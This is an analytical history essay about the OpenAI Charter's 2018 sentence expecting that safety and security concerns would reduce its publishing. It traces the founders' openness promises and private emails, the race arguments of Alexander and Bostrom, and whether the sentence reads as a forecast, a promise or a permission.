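# The OpenAI Charter's 2018 forecast that safety concerns would reduce its publishing

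## OpenAI's promises of openness before the 2018 Charter

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit research laboratory. Silicon Valley founders and machine-learning researchers announced it on 11 December 2015. Its goal, according to OpenAI (2015), was to advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without needing to earn a financial return. Sam Altman, of the startup incubator Y Combinator, and Elon Musk co-chaired it. Ilya Sutskever, a deep-learning expert from Google, directed the research, and Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, became chief technology officer. The backers committed $1 billion, but the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years.

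In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles. The Charter states that OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nobody had built such a system, and OpenAI called the timeline for building one uncertain.

The Charter groups OpenAI's commitments under four headings. Under "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI promises to use any influence it gains over AGI for everyone's good and says its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. "Long-term safety" covers the research needed to make AGI safe and includes an unusual pledge to stop competing with a careful rival that comes close to AGI first, and to start helping it. Under "Technical leadership", OpenAI argues that it must work at the cutting edge because advocacy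 alone would not be enough. "Cooperative orientation" deals with other institutions and with public goods. This section, rather than the one on safety, says that OpenAI published most of its AI research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. People have since quoted that sentence both to defend the company's growing secrecy and to attack it. Whether the sentence departed from OpenAI's earlier promises depends on what those promises were, and they were more complicated than the name "OpenAI" suggests.

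### What a laboratory can publish or withhold

"Open" is a loose word in AI research, because a laboratory that makes a model can release several things separately. The most familiar is the paper, which reports an idea and its results. Some papers also describe the full method, including the model's size, how long it trained and on how many chips, and which settings mattered. Without those details, other researchers learn that something works but not how to repeat it. The laboratory can also release the training data and the code that turns the data into a model.

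A model's weights are the numbers it has learned by the end of its training. Anyone with the weights and the necessary hardware can run the model, retrain it and remove any restraints its makers added, and the makers cannot take the weights back. A laboratory can instead keep all of this private and offer access through an application programming interface (API), which lets outsiders send requests to the laboratory's servers and receive the model's answers. The laboratory can then monitor use, charge for it and cut off users it distrusts. OpenAI did not define "traditional publishing" in the Charter, but the phrase most naturally means papers detailed enough for others to reproduce the work, often with code.

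The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, extended the list beyond technical products to a laboratory's safety techniques, its current and expected capabilities, its goals and its governance. A laboratory can be open about some of these and not others. Bostrom also wrote that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with the code. Much of what OpenAI offered in 2015 was therefore close to normal practice in the field. OpenAI stood out because it put openness in its name and gave a political reason for it.

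### The public promise and the private conditions

The launch announcement addressed publication in one sentence, which said that OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work, "whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and would share any patents with the world. Fortune (2015) printed the passage the same day and interpreted it as a response to research that is published in papers but follows commercial interests. The promise is modest if read literally, because it encourages publication without requiring it and does not list model weights among the things to be published.

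Altman went much further in an interview that he and Musk gave to the journalist Steven Levy for the launch. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) reproduces the exchange. Levy asked whether OpenAI's work might surpass human intelligence. Altman expected that it would, "but it will just be open source and useable by everyone". He said that outsiders who adapted the work would not have to share their changes, but he stated without conditions that "any of the work that we do will be available to everyone".

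Musk and Altman argued that openness would make AI safer by spreading power. They assumed that somebody would build very capable AI. If a single company or person controlled it, nothing could counteract that system when it went wrong or its owner turned out to be malicious. If many people had AI of roughly equal strength, the decent majority could contain the few who misused it, much as they do now. Levy objected that a "Dr. Evil" could use the technology too. Musk replied that the founders had debated this quite a bit, and Altman answered that many AIs holding one another in check were safer than one AI vastly stronger than everything else. Bostrom quotes Musk as saying in the same interview that the best defense against misuse is to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". The argument assumes that the systems will be comparable in strength, that their owners can control them, and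 that defenders can keep up with attackers.

The written announcement may have included a safety condition for a few days. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), which appeared the day after the launch, quotes the founders as wanting AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The copy now on OpenAI's website ends at "as possible", as did the version Alexander quoted five days after the magazine. Drafts that Musk and Altman had exchanged on 8 December spoke of disseminating AI technology as broadly as possible, also without the qualifier. The word "safely" is weak evidence of anyone's intentions, but it suggests that someone thought the limit worth stating.

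The founders' private correspondence is better evidence, and it shows Altman considering limits on openness from the beginning. It became public only years later, largely through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. On 24 June 2015, while OpenAI was still being planned, Altman told Musk that a future in which individuals held the power of AI seemed the safest, and that safety should be "a first-class requirement". He also said the founders would have an ongoing conversation about "what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". Musk replied, "Agree on all".

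On 20 November, three weeks before the launch, Altman proposed to Musk that the bylaws require the board's consent before the laboratory released "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and that the researchers' employment contracts refer to this rule. Musk's reply dealt with corporate structure and pay and did not mention the rule, so the exchange shows what Altman had in mind but not what the organization adopted. The proposal is hard to reconcile with the interview, because a board that can refuse to release a dangerous technology cannot also guarantee that everything the laboratory makes will be available to everyone. The public promise left out this exception, perhaps because Altman thought it too remote to mention or too awkward for a launch.

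### Alexander's objection and Sutskever's reply

Alexander published his essay on 17 December 2015, six days after the launch, and took the statements in the interview at face value. The essay opens with a parable in which idealists in the 1920s fear that one country will monopolize the atom bomb, so they design a bomb that anyone can build from car parts and mail the instructions to every household. When assembly goes wrong, the bomb usually explodes and destroys the hemisphere, and within a week both hemispheres have been destroyed.

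The main argument concerns a race between two hypothetical developers. Dr. Good will test her system until she is confident that it is safe, while Dr. Amoral will skip the tests. This saves him time, so he would win if they were otherwise evenly matched. The best hope is that the most capable researchers join Dr. Good and give her a lead. But if she publishes her work as she goes, Dr. Amoral can download her plans while she is still testing, run them on his own supercomputer and complete the last step himself. Publishing would therefore remove her lead, and the pace of development would depend on the most careless person in the world.

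Alexander said that this depends on two assumptions. One is a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from feeble to far beyond human ability too quickly for anyone to react. In his example, a system is as clever as a cow on 1 January and has started on engineering projects around the sun by 1 February. The other is that powerful AI is hard to control, so the question of who "uses" it hardly arises. On his account, openness does the most harm under these conditions, when the danger is extinction. He granted that OpenAI's model makes the most sense if progress is slow and the systems are docile, but he thought that a monopoly would not be so terrible then. Microsoft once dominated personal computing and rivals overtook it anyway, and governments can break companies up.

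Alexander's argument is weakest where he dismisses the danger of monopoly. He is untroubled by the prospect of one corporation taking over the world because he thinks human extinction would be far worse, but a reader who thinks permanent rule by a few people is nearly as bad, or much more likely, will judge the risks differently. His argument also applies much less to a laboratory that publishes early work and stops in time than to one that publishes everything forever. He partly recognized this, and ended by hoping that OpenAI's leaders had a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly.

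On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the released email sent Musk a link to the essay and warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman, and Sutskever replied the same morning with a fair summary of the essay's objection. If a hard takeoff occurs, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then a laboratory that open-sources everything makes it easy for an unscrupulous person with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build unsafe AI.

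He then accepted the conclusion, at least for later. He wrote that it would make sense for OpenAI to "start being less open" as the day when it could build AI drew nearer. The company's name, he explained, meant that everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

Sutskever also gave a different reason for openness in the meantime from the one in the launch interview. He wrote that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk had told Altman in December that the whole point of the launch release was to attract top talent, and Brockman had wanted its message to appeal to the researchers they hoped to hire. Bostrom explains that gifted young researchers want to publish because publication shows their skill to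 peers and future employers, so a laboratory that competes for them has a reason to be open that has nothing to do with altruism. Once a laboratory can attract people with money, computing power or fame, it has less need to let them publish, whether or not their work has become more dangerous.

### What OpenAI told the public in 2016

Later in January the founding team answered questions on Reddit and publicly stated a version of the condition. Futurism reprinted a selection of the answers. Asked what OpenAI would do if openness and safety came into tension, Brockman replied that only the mission was immutable: "Everything else is a tactic that helps us achieve that goal." He wrote that being quite open had the best impact for the moment, but that this might change, and that OpenAI would put safety first in an irreconcilable conflict. He promised to be transparent about any change of approach,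 unless the transparency itself seemed unsafe.

Brockman, the chief technology officer, plainly described openness as conditional within weeks of the launch. Apart from danger, he could already imagine giving up some openness for positive impact if an important collaboration required OpenAI to write proprietary code for a company. He said OpenAI would accept such work only as a very rare exception and for an exceptional benefit beyond that company.

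Other answers in the thread promised more openness. Brockman said that OpenAI would post its code publicly on GitHub. Wojciech Zaremba, another founder, wrote that OpenAI intended to do most of its research on publicly available data. If it relied on a company's private data, it would try to persuade the company to release an anonymized version, or use less of it.

Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, explained the name on Reddit in almost the words of his email, writing that "Open" meant OpenAI wanted everyone to benefit from the fruits of AI as much as possible. In the email, he had also told his colleagues that OpenAI should become less open as the technology advanced, and that it would be fine not to share the science. On Reddit, he wrote instead that if OpenAI one day made a discovery that made it easy to build something malicious, it would be "extremely thoughtful about how to distribute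 the result". This indicated that OpenAI's openness had limits, but he did not mention recruitment or say that he already expected OpenAI to reach those limits.

Brockman came closer to saying so on 21 March 2016, when he sent Musk the answers he proposed to give the fact checker for a *Wired* article on OpenAI. He wrote that giving the research away was the best approach in the short term, but that in the longer term it might be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He added that OpenAI would in all cases give away the benefits of all its research. Musk replied, "Sounds good". The email was private, but Brockman wrote the answers for a journalist, which is evidence against the idea that the founders meant to keep the condition secret. They were less careful to include it in the grander statements that people remembered.

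Brockman's answer also changed OpenAI's promise from sharing the technology itself, as Altman had offered in the launch interview, to sharing its benefits. People who have the technology do not have to trust OpenAI, but a laboratory that keeps the technology and distributes the benefits decides what those benefits are and who gets them. This is close to the concentration of power that wide access was supposed to prevent. The change may look good to someone who accepts Alexander's argument, but it gives up the original reason for openness.

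### Bostrom on starting open and closing later

By August 2016 the discussion had grown large enough for Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) to survey it in *Clopen AI*, where she asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed. The most thorough treatment was Bostrom (2016), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute, his research center at Oxford. The journal *Global Policy* published it in May 2017.

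Bostrom expects openness to do more good than harm in the near term, despite worries about military uses and surveillance. One person's use of software or knowledge of algorithms doesn't leave less for others, so releasing them spreads existing techniques at little cost.

For the long term, by contrast, he is concerned with two problems that very advanced AI would raise: how to make such systems do what their designers intend, and how to ensure that whoever commands them uses them for the common good. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, and the race is closer. If a working system needs six more months before its makers can control it, a developer two years ahead can take that time, but one with rivals close behind would lose its lead by waiting. A developer in a close race would also lose its lead by using a safe version of the system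 that ran a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

Bostrom's argument reaches Alexander's conclusion with fewer assumptions. It requires only a close race and a safety measure that takes time or reduces performance. The leader need not face a reckless villain or a takeoff measured in weeks. Bostrom also doubts the founders' claim that many AIs would keep one another in check. He notes that a large number of AIs might not stay under human control, and that the existence of many competing humans did little to protect other hominid species. If the AIs all descend from the same published code, they may also share the same flaw.

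He also sees advantages in openness. It makes a small group less likely to monopolize the benefits of AI, and it lets outside experts work on safety. Outsiders may also be less prone to groupthink about whether a system is safe than the people building it. On balance, he judges that openness about science and source code makes matters worse in the long run by tightening the race, but he stresses that his analysis is preliminary.

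Bostrom also considers timing. If advanced AI is still far away, whatever a laboratory could publish today will have spread by the final stage anyway, so publishing it now does little harm. A project might therefore start out open and switch to a closed policy at the right moment. This is Sutskever's plan, worked out by someone outside the company, and it has a problem Bostrom recognized. A main attraction of openness was the assurance that nobody would end up monopolizing AI, but a policy that the laboratory can reverse "cannot serve as a credible commitment" to share anything, since the laboratory is free to drop it when sharing would matter most.

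Bostrom considered openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", so long as it did not reveal too much else, and he also welcomed openness about goals and governance. He found openness about capabilities more mixed, because it helps society prepare but may also spur rivals on. In a June post on its technical goals, OpenAI (2016) had said that it wanted to share its plans and capabilities along the way. In outline, both Bostrom's recommendations and the Charter have openness about research declining over time and openness about safety work continuing or growing. This similarity does not prove that OpenAI took the idea from him, but the group of people working on these questions was small. Bostrom thanks the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who was working at OpenAI by April 2017, for comments.

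### From the website to the Charter

Before the Charter, OpenAI repeated on its own website the condition it had stated on Reddit. An undated copy of its "About" page, from when OpenAI had 60 staff, contains the closest public precursor to the 2018 sentence. OpenAI wrote there that it published at the top machine-learning conferences, open-sourced software tools, and would "not keep information private for private benefit". In the long term, however, it expected to create "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns". The pledge about private benefit ruled out secrecy for commercial reasons, and OpenAI did not repeat it in the Charter.

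In the spring of 2017 the blogger Ben Hoffman argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that DeepMind, the London laboratory owned by Google, had held a comfortable lead and could have slowed down when its work became dangerous. He said that OpenAI's arrival had turned this into a race, and that its publications would help create more competitors, some of them less careful. A reader objected in the comments that Sutskever and Brockman had both said they would not release dangerous work, and that the mission statement on OpenAI's website discussed the matter. Hoffman replied that this looked to him more like "strategic ambiguity" than nuance. He thought it right to judge OpenAI by its public marketing, because institutional incentives matter much more than hints from insiders. Another commenter doubted that OpenAI had started the race, pointing out that several large companies were in it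 before OpenAI existed.

Alexander, Bostrom and Hoffman were all worried about superintelligence. In February 2018, two months before the Charter, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) gave a more immediate reason for publishing less. It considered only technologies that already existed or were plausible within five years, and only deliberate uses of AI to harm the security of others. It expressly excluded the danger of developers racing one another, which had been the center of the earlier debate. Three of its 26 authors, Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI.

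They argue that AI is "dual-use", meaning that AI systems, and the knowledge of how to design them, can serve both good and harmful ends. Some attacks are rare today because they take skilled human labor. In spear phishing, for example, an attacker writes a deceptive message tailored to one victim. Once software does that work, the attack costs less, more people can carry it out, and they can aim it at more targets. AI will also make new attacks possible, such as impersonation by synthetic speech. They conclude that researchers share responsibility for misuse and should let it influence what they work on and the norms they follow.

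Brundage and colleagues name openness as one of four areas for further research. They see a need to "reimagine norms and institutions around the openness of research", and suggest where to start. Researchers in especially sensitive areas could assess the risks of a result before publishing it. Developers could license access to a system from a central point, an idea close to API access. Groups could share work under arrangements that favor safety and security. These were options to explore, and they were not OpenAI policy, since only three of the paper's many authors worked there. But the case for holding research back no longer depended on a hard takeoff or a race to superintelligence, because a fraudster could misuse a good text generator.

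## What the publishing sentence says: forecast, promise or permission

By April 2018 OpenAI's leaders had said several times, in private and in public, that its openness had conditions. OpenAI then wrote this into the Charter, which it meant to follow throughout the development of AGI. A few of the publishing sentence's 36 words determine what it commits OpenAI to.

### The wording, clause by clause

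The sentence relies on the one before it, in which OpenAI wrote that it was "committed to providing public goods" to help society on the way to AGI. In economics, a public good is something that is hard to keep people from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. A paper posted online fits this definition well, but a model behind an API does not, because its owner can charge for it or refuse access. OpenAI did not define the term, and may simply have meant things that benefit the public.

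The Charter then describes OpenAI's practice in 2018, in guarded terms: "Today this includes publishing most of our AI research". "Most" implies that OpenAI already kept some research back, "includes" implies that publishing was one public good among several, and "today" limits the claim to the time of writing. OpenAI therefore committed itself to public goods and gave publishing as its current example. If it later replaced its papers with some other public good, such as free tools for testing AI systems, it could claim to have honored the commitment.

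OpenAI then wrote, "we expect that safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing", and gave no date beyond "in the future". Because the subject of "reduce" is "concerns" rather than "we", the reduction sounds like something that would happen to OpenAI, although its own people would make every such decision. OpenAI also cited only safety and security as causes, and did not mention competition, revenue or the wishes of a business partner, though Brockman had said on Reddit in 2016 that he could imagine writing proprietary code for a company in rare cases.

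OpenAI expected the same concerns to have a second effect, "increasing the importance of sharing safety, policy, and standards research". Policy research deals with how governments and other institutions should handle AI, and standards research presumably deals with common rules for building and testing it. OpenAI wrote that sharing this work would become more important, but not that it would share more of it.

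### Three readings

The sentence "You'll be more punctual in the future", an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, may be a prediction, a command or a threat. The Charter's sentence about publishing can likewise plausibly be read as a forecast, a promise or a permission.

If the sentence is a forecast, which can be true or false, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research in the traditional way, and that sharing safety, policy and standards research would matter more.

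If the sentence is a promise, OpenAI can keep it or break it. Keeping it means continuing to publish most of its research, except where safety or security concerns prevent that, and sharing its safety, policy and standards research.

If the publishing sentence is a permission, OpenAI reserved the freedom to publish less, but only for safety or security reasons. It can use that freedom, leave it unused, or exceed it by withholding research for other reasons.

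"We expect" suggests a forecast, and the choice of verb looks deliberate when compared with the rest of the Charter. OpenAI wrote "we commit" about using its influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and about helping a careful rival that gets close to AGI first. It wrote "we will" about cooperating with other institutions, and "we'll strive" about leading in the areas that suit its mission. The closest parallel to "we expect" is "We anticipate needing to marshal substantial resources", which also predicts OpenAI's own conduct. OpenAI would not have broken a promise if it had turned out to need little money.

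There is also support for reading the publishing sentence as a promise. OpenAI introduced all four groups of principles with the words "we commit to the following principles", so a general commitment covers the sentence, which also sits next to a specific commitment to public goods. The case is strongest for safety research, because under "Long-term safety" OpenAI also committed to driving the "broad adoption of such research across the AI community", which is hard to do without sharing it. The case is weakest for publishing in general, because OpenAI switched from "committed" to "expect" when it turned to publishing less. Some readers miss the switch. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, summarizes the OpenAI Charter as committing OpenAI to publish its research while acknowledging possible safety and security constraints. That summary, which a second editor had not yet checked,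 describes a promise with an exception and omits "today" and "expect".

The permission reading depends on the word "but", which sets the expected reduction against the commitment to public goods. It also requires the promise reading to be partly true, because a laboratory doesn't need permission to withhold its own research unless it has given people reason to expect it to publish, as OpenAI had done since 2015. OpenAI named safety and security as the grounds, so a reader can fairly infer that the permission doesn't cover other grounds, although the sentence does not contain the word "only".

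On balance, the words make a promise about public goods, followed by a forecast about publishing, and only imply permission. A paraphrase such as "OpenAI said it would publish less" can easily lose the difference between a forecast and a promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Speech Acts* points out the same ambiguity in "She said that she would be more punctual in the future", which could report either a prediction or a promise.

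OpenAI is responsible for the sentence even if it is only a forecast. In *A simple theory of promising*, the philosopher Owens (2006) imagines someone who has not quite decided whether to join a demonstration, but tells the organizer that he will probably be there and that she can keep him a seat on the coach. He owes her sincerity, a reasonable prediction given what he knows about himself, and a warning if he later finds that he won't come. He would owe her his presence only if he had promised it.

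By that standard, OpenAI had to believe in 2018 that safety concerns would reduce its publishing, and to have grounds for believing it. Sutskever's email of January 2016 is good evidence that at least one leader believed this. OpenAI also had to correct the forecast if its expectations changed about how much its publishing would fall or why. If its leaders later expected competition to be the main reason for publishing less, they should have told the Charter's readers, even though publishing was falling as forecast.

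Owens also argues that nobody can promise by accident, because a promise requires the intention to take on an obligation. This counts against reading "we expect" as a promise, though that intention is harder to establish for a document that many people inside and outside OpenAI helped shape. Whether the Charter is legally binding is a separate question.

### Forecasting one's own conduct

In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out that the usual methods for judging forecasts assume that a forecast doesn't affect the outcome, just as a weather forecast doesn't affect the weather. They study forecasts that do affect the outcome. They call such a forecast *F* correct if *F* = *P*(*Y* | do(*F*)), which means that the forecast matches the probabilities of the outcome *Y* once somebody has made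 the forecast. A forecast is self-fulfilling if making it causes it to be correct, and self-defeating if making it causes it to be wrong. For example, a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases is self-defeating if it leads a government to impose social distancing that prevents the rise.

OpenAI could influence whether its forecast came true, because it decides what it publishes. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) mentions research on this situation, in which experts report a forecast and can then change the odds of the event. Announcing the forecast could also make it more likely to come true. Researchers who insist on publishing might take jobs elsewhere after reading it, and a manager who wanted to withhold a paper could point to the Charter. We can only guess how much this mattered at OpenAI, but it would make the forecast self-fulfilling in the strict sense that the announcement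 itself helped bring about the outcome.

A small calculation shows what control over the outcome does to a forecaster's record. The Brier score, a standard measure, is −(*f* − *y*)², where *f* is the stated probability of an event and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The best possible score is zero. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a laboratory will publish less, and reports this honestly. If the outsider is right about the odds, the expected score is 0.7 × (−0.09) + 0.3 × (−0.49), or −0.21. The laboratory can announce a probability of 100 percent, publish less, and score zero. It does better than the outsider without knowing anything about the dangers of AI. (OpenAI gave no probability, so nobody can score its actual sentence this way.)

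*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general result. When a prediction can influence the outcome, the report with the best expected score generally does not match what the expert believes. OpenAI stood to gain some credit for foresight, though it was not competing for a score.

So if OpenAI did publish less after 2018, that is weak evidence that it foresaw anything, because a laboratory that had simply come to prefer secrecy would also publish less. Whether the unpublished results were dangerous is more informative, since OpenAI could not bring that about by deciding to, as it could with publishing less. OpenAI would deserve more credit if outside experts, or laboratories with different commercial interests, independently judged the same kind of work too risky to publish.

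The sentence may be a statement of intention phrased as a forecast. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) distinguishes the two by how the speaker would justify them. Someone making a forecast offers evidence, while someone expressing an intention offers a reason for acting. OpenAI could have offered evidence that it would publish less, such as that laboratories tend to become secretive as their work grows valuable. It instead cited safety and security concerns, which are reasons for withholding work.

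The distinction affects who is at fault when things turn out otherwise. In Anscombe's example, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the purchases don't match the man's list, he has made a mistake in shopping, but if they don't match the detective's, the mistake is in the detective's list. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains, she held that failing to do what one intends is usually a mistake "of performance" and not one of judgment. If OpenAI had kept publishing research it knew to be dangerous, most people would have said that it acted badly, and few that it forecast badly. To that extent, the Charter's sentence is more like the man's list than the detective's.

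It does not follow that OpenAI made a promise. Owens notes that a person can say "I have now decided to go" and add that he is not promising, and the listener may still rely on what he said. OpenAI could also coherently predict choices it had not yet made, because in 2018 it was not deciding about papers that nobody had written, and different people might make those decisions later. This holds even if, as some philosophers believe, nobody can rationally assign probabilities to their own options while deciding among them. *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) disputes that view.

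### What the sentence leaves open

OpenAI did not say how much less it would publish. "Most" of its research could mean 55 percent or 95 percent, and "reduce" could mean any drop from that level, from a few fewer papers to a complete stop.

The Charter also didn't say when OpenAI would publish less. It gave no date and no trigger, such as a model reaching some level of ability. OpenAI was more specific in its pledge to help a rival, where it gave a typical trigger of "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

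The sentence also doesn't specify who would decide to publish less. The Charter includes neither the board approval that Altman had proposed in 2015 nor the "formal processes" that OpenAI's website had mentioned. OpenAI later gave some of this power over its models to the board's Safety and Security Committee, announced in May 2024. The committee could delay a major model release until its safety concerns were settled, according to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the committee's task as overseeing safety and security in "model development and deployment". Neither description mentions research papers.

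"Safety" could refer to accidents with systems that don't do what their makers intend, misuse by criminals or governments, or a race in which developers skip precautions. Each would justify withholding different things. A laboratory worried about a race might hide almost any advance, even a method for training a robot to walk, which it would have no reason to hide if it were worried only about fraud.

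The meaning of "security" matters more. The word may refer to the security of other people, as it did for Brundage and colleagues, to national security, or to the security of OpenAI's own computers and secrets. If it includes protection against theft by rivals, ordinary commercial secrecy counts as a "security concern", and almost any decision to withhold research would confirm the forecast.

The meanings overlap when a reckless developer could copy OpenAI's work and skip the safety tests, as Dr. Amoral does in Alexander's essay, because guarding the work then protects everyone. If the rival is as careful as OpenAI and only wants its customers, guarding the work protects OpenAI's income. On a fair reading, theft is a security concern only if the thief, or whoever gets the work next, would be dangerous to others. This keeps the named cause separate from commercial interest, as an ordinary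 reader in 2018 would have understood it to be. But the Charter's text does not settle the point, and OpenAI could apply the broader meaning without contradicting it.

### Withholding a paper and withholding a model

OpenAI did not mention models or weights in the publishing sentence, and keeping back a paper has different effects from keeping back a model.

A full paper mainly helps other laboratories, because its readers still need the data, chips, money and skill to train the system. Someone who could never have trained it can run downloaded weights within hours. A laboratory that fears fraudsters and propagandists therefore has good reason to withhold the weights, and may do little harm by publishing the paper, at least while training a copy remains expensive. Withholding only the weights does much less against a race between developers, because serious competitors can read the paper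 and train their own systems.

The arguments for secrecy before 2018 therefore supported withholding different things. Alexander and Bostrom worried that competitors would catch up, which is a reason to withhold methods, while Brundage and colleagues worried about misuse, which is more often a reason to withhold working systems. The publishing sentence fits the case for withholding methods better. Yet when OpenAI first applied it, to the language model GPT-2 in 2019, the worry was about "releasing the weights", as Altman (2026) recalled in *Our principles*.

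### Four invented laboratories

Suppose four laboratories had each adopted the publishing sentence, together with the commitment before it, and then behaved differently.

| What the laboratory does | As a forecast | As a promise | As a permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops publishing to protect its revenue | False | Broken | Exceeded |
| Stops publishing for safety reasons, but shares no safety research | Partly true | Broken | Used, not exceeded |
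| Never publishes less | Not fulfilled, but never conclusively false | Kept | Unused |
| Publishes full papers but withholds the weights | Not fulfilled | Kept | Unused |

If a laboratory forecasts that safety concerns will reduce its publishing, and then publishes less to protect its revenue, its forecast is false because it gave the wrong cause. Someone who only counted its papers would think the forecast had come true. The forecast would have been right if it had said only "we expect to publish less".

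If a laboratory stops publishing for safety reasons and shares no safety research, its forecast was right about both the fall in publishing and the cause. Whether the rest of the forecast was right depends on what "importance" means. Taken literally, sharing safety research may well have become more important, and the laboratory is failing to do it. But the clause explains how a laboratory will go on providing public goods, so a reader would expect some sharing to follow, and on that reading the rest of the forecast is false. The laboratory has broken the promise unless the safety research would itself give away dangerous methods, which is hard to believe of all of it. The permission still holds, because it covers withholding for safety reasons and the word "while" doesn't make it conditional on sharing anything in return.

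The forecast reading differs most clearly from the other two if the laboratory never publishes less. It has then broken no promise about publishing and exceeded no permission, but what it expected has not happened. Because it gave no date, it can always answer that the time has not come. It can also say that no serious safety concern ever arose, which treats the sentence as a conditional forecast that publishing will fall if such concerns arise. Boeken and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts, such as climate projections for different amounts of air pollution, in some settings where predictions affect outcomes. They also note that nobody can check by observation any part of a conditional forecast that concerns circumstances that never occur. If serious concerns did arise and the laboratory published anyway, it cannot defend the forecast as conditional, and it may have broken the Charter's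 separate promise to avoid enabling harmful uses of AI.

The conclusions about the laboratory that withholds only weights assume that "traditional publishing" means papers. In that sense, its publishing has not fallen, and it needs no permission to withhold its models because it never promised to release them. If "publishing" covers every kind of release, the forecast has started to come true and the laboratory is using its permission. People can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether OpenAI's forecast was right, so any test of it has to count papers and models separately.

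### Three claims to test

The forecast comes apart into three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The first claim is that OpenAI's traditional publishing will fall. The right measure is the share of its research that OpenAI publishes in reproducible form. The number of papers is a poor measure because a growing laboratory can publish more papers every year while keeping a larger share of its work secret, and because a paper can omit the details others need to repeat the work. Outsiders cannot calculate the reproducible share, since they do not know what OpenAI keeps back, but they can compare what it disclosed about its most important systems before and after 2018.

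The second claim is that safety and security concerns cause the fall in publishing. Testing it means judging whether OpenAI would have published the same work had it been harmless, or withheld it anyway for commercial reasons. OpenAI's stated reasons are some evidence. It helps more to know whether people at OpenAI raised the concern before the decision, whether the concern fits the particular work withheld, and whether OpenAI published that work once the concern had passed. OpenAI may have had more than one motive, in which case the question is how much each contributed.

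The third claim is that sharing safety, policy and standards research will become more important. Importance is hard to observe, so a test has to use what OpenAI shares as a stand-in. The proportion of papers that are about safety can be misleading. If a laboratory cuts its output from 100 papers a year to 40 but still publishes 10 on safety, that proportion rises from 10 to 25 percent, although outsiders receive no more safety research than before. A fair test would assess how much such research OpenAI shares, and whether other researchers can check it and use it on their own systems.

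## How readers took the sentence in 2018

OpenAI published the Charter on 9 April 2018, when it was still a nonprofit and had no commercial product. The sentence about publishing comes at the very end, and several people who wrote about the Charter that year did not mention it. Those who did were mostly friendly or neutral.

### Forum comments and press reports

The day the OpenAI Charter appeared, someone posted a link to it on an online forum where many members worried about the dangers of advanced AI. Two people commented. The first found the Charter "pretty encouraging" because OpenAI's goals had seemed dubious or confusing a few years earlier. This commenter remembered a plan to "give everyone an AGI" but wasn't sure whether it had been real or a caricature. They thought the new principles at least seemed reasonable, but they hadn't followed OpenAI closely enough to know whether it could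 stick to them.

The second commenter traced the idea to the launch interview in which Altman promised that OpenAI's work would be available to everyone. This person replied that OpenAI's actual staff had always treated openness as conditional, and quoted Brockman's answer on Reddit and an early interview in which the researcher Andrej Karpathy called the company's name a misnomer. Neither commenter discussed the publishing sentence itself, though the second wrote about openness in general.

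The first commenter saw the Charter as a retreat from the name "Open" and welcomed it, reasoning that if giving everyone an AGI was a bad idea, OpenAI was right to drop it.

In June another member of the forum asked, in a general discussion thread, why nobody there seemed to have mentioned the Charter. The link had been up for about two months, so evidently few members had noticed it. The commenter quoted in full the pledge to stop competing with a careful rival and the sentence about publishing, and called the Charter "incredibly good and pretty important news". The commenter thought it was genuine and not an attempt to appease critics, but worried that this was naive because other members had said nothing. The commenter didn't explain why publishing less was good, though a reader who agreed with Hoffman that shared results help careless developers could easily have supplied a reason.

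Three comments appeared on this forum. One quoted the publishing sentence, but none discussed it separately from the rest of the Charter.

A newsletter that summarized research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, also made the Charter one of its highlights that spring. Its author was "very excited" and took the Charter as a sign that the important developers could cooperate and avoid a race. The author considered the pledge to stop competing the key quotation. The entry does not mention publishing.

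*Timeline of OpenAI*, a wiki page on the organization's history, had an entry on the Charter by 4 May 2018. Its editor chose the same two passages as the forum member did in June, and reported that OpenAI "expects to reduce its traditional publishing in the future due to safety concerns". The paraphrase correctly presents this as a forecast, not a promise. But it leaves out security, the second of OpenAI's two stated reasons, and the clause saying that sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important.

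The timeline's editor also listed discussions of the Charter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and on Reddit's machine-learning forum, but gave only their titles.

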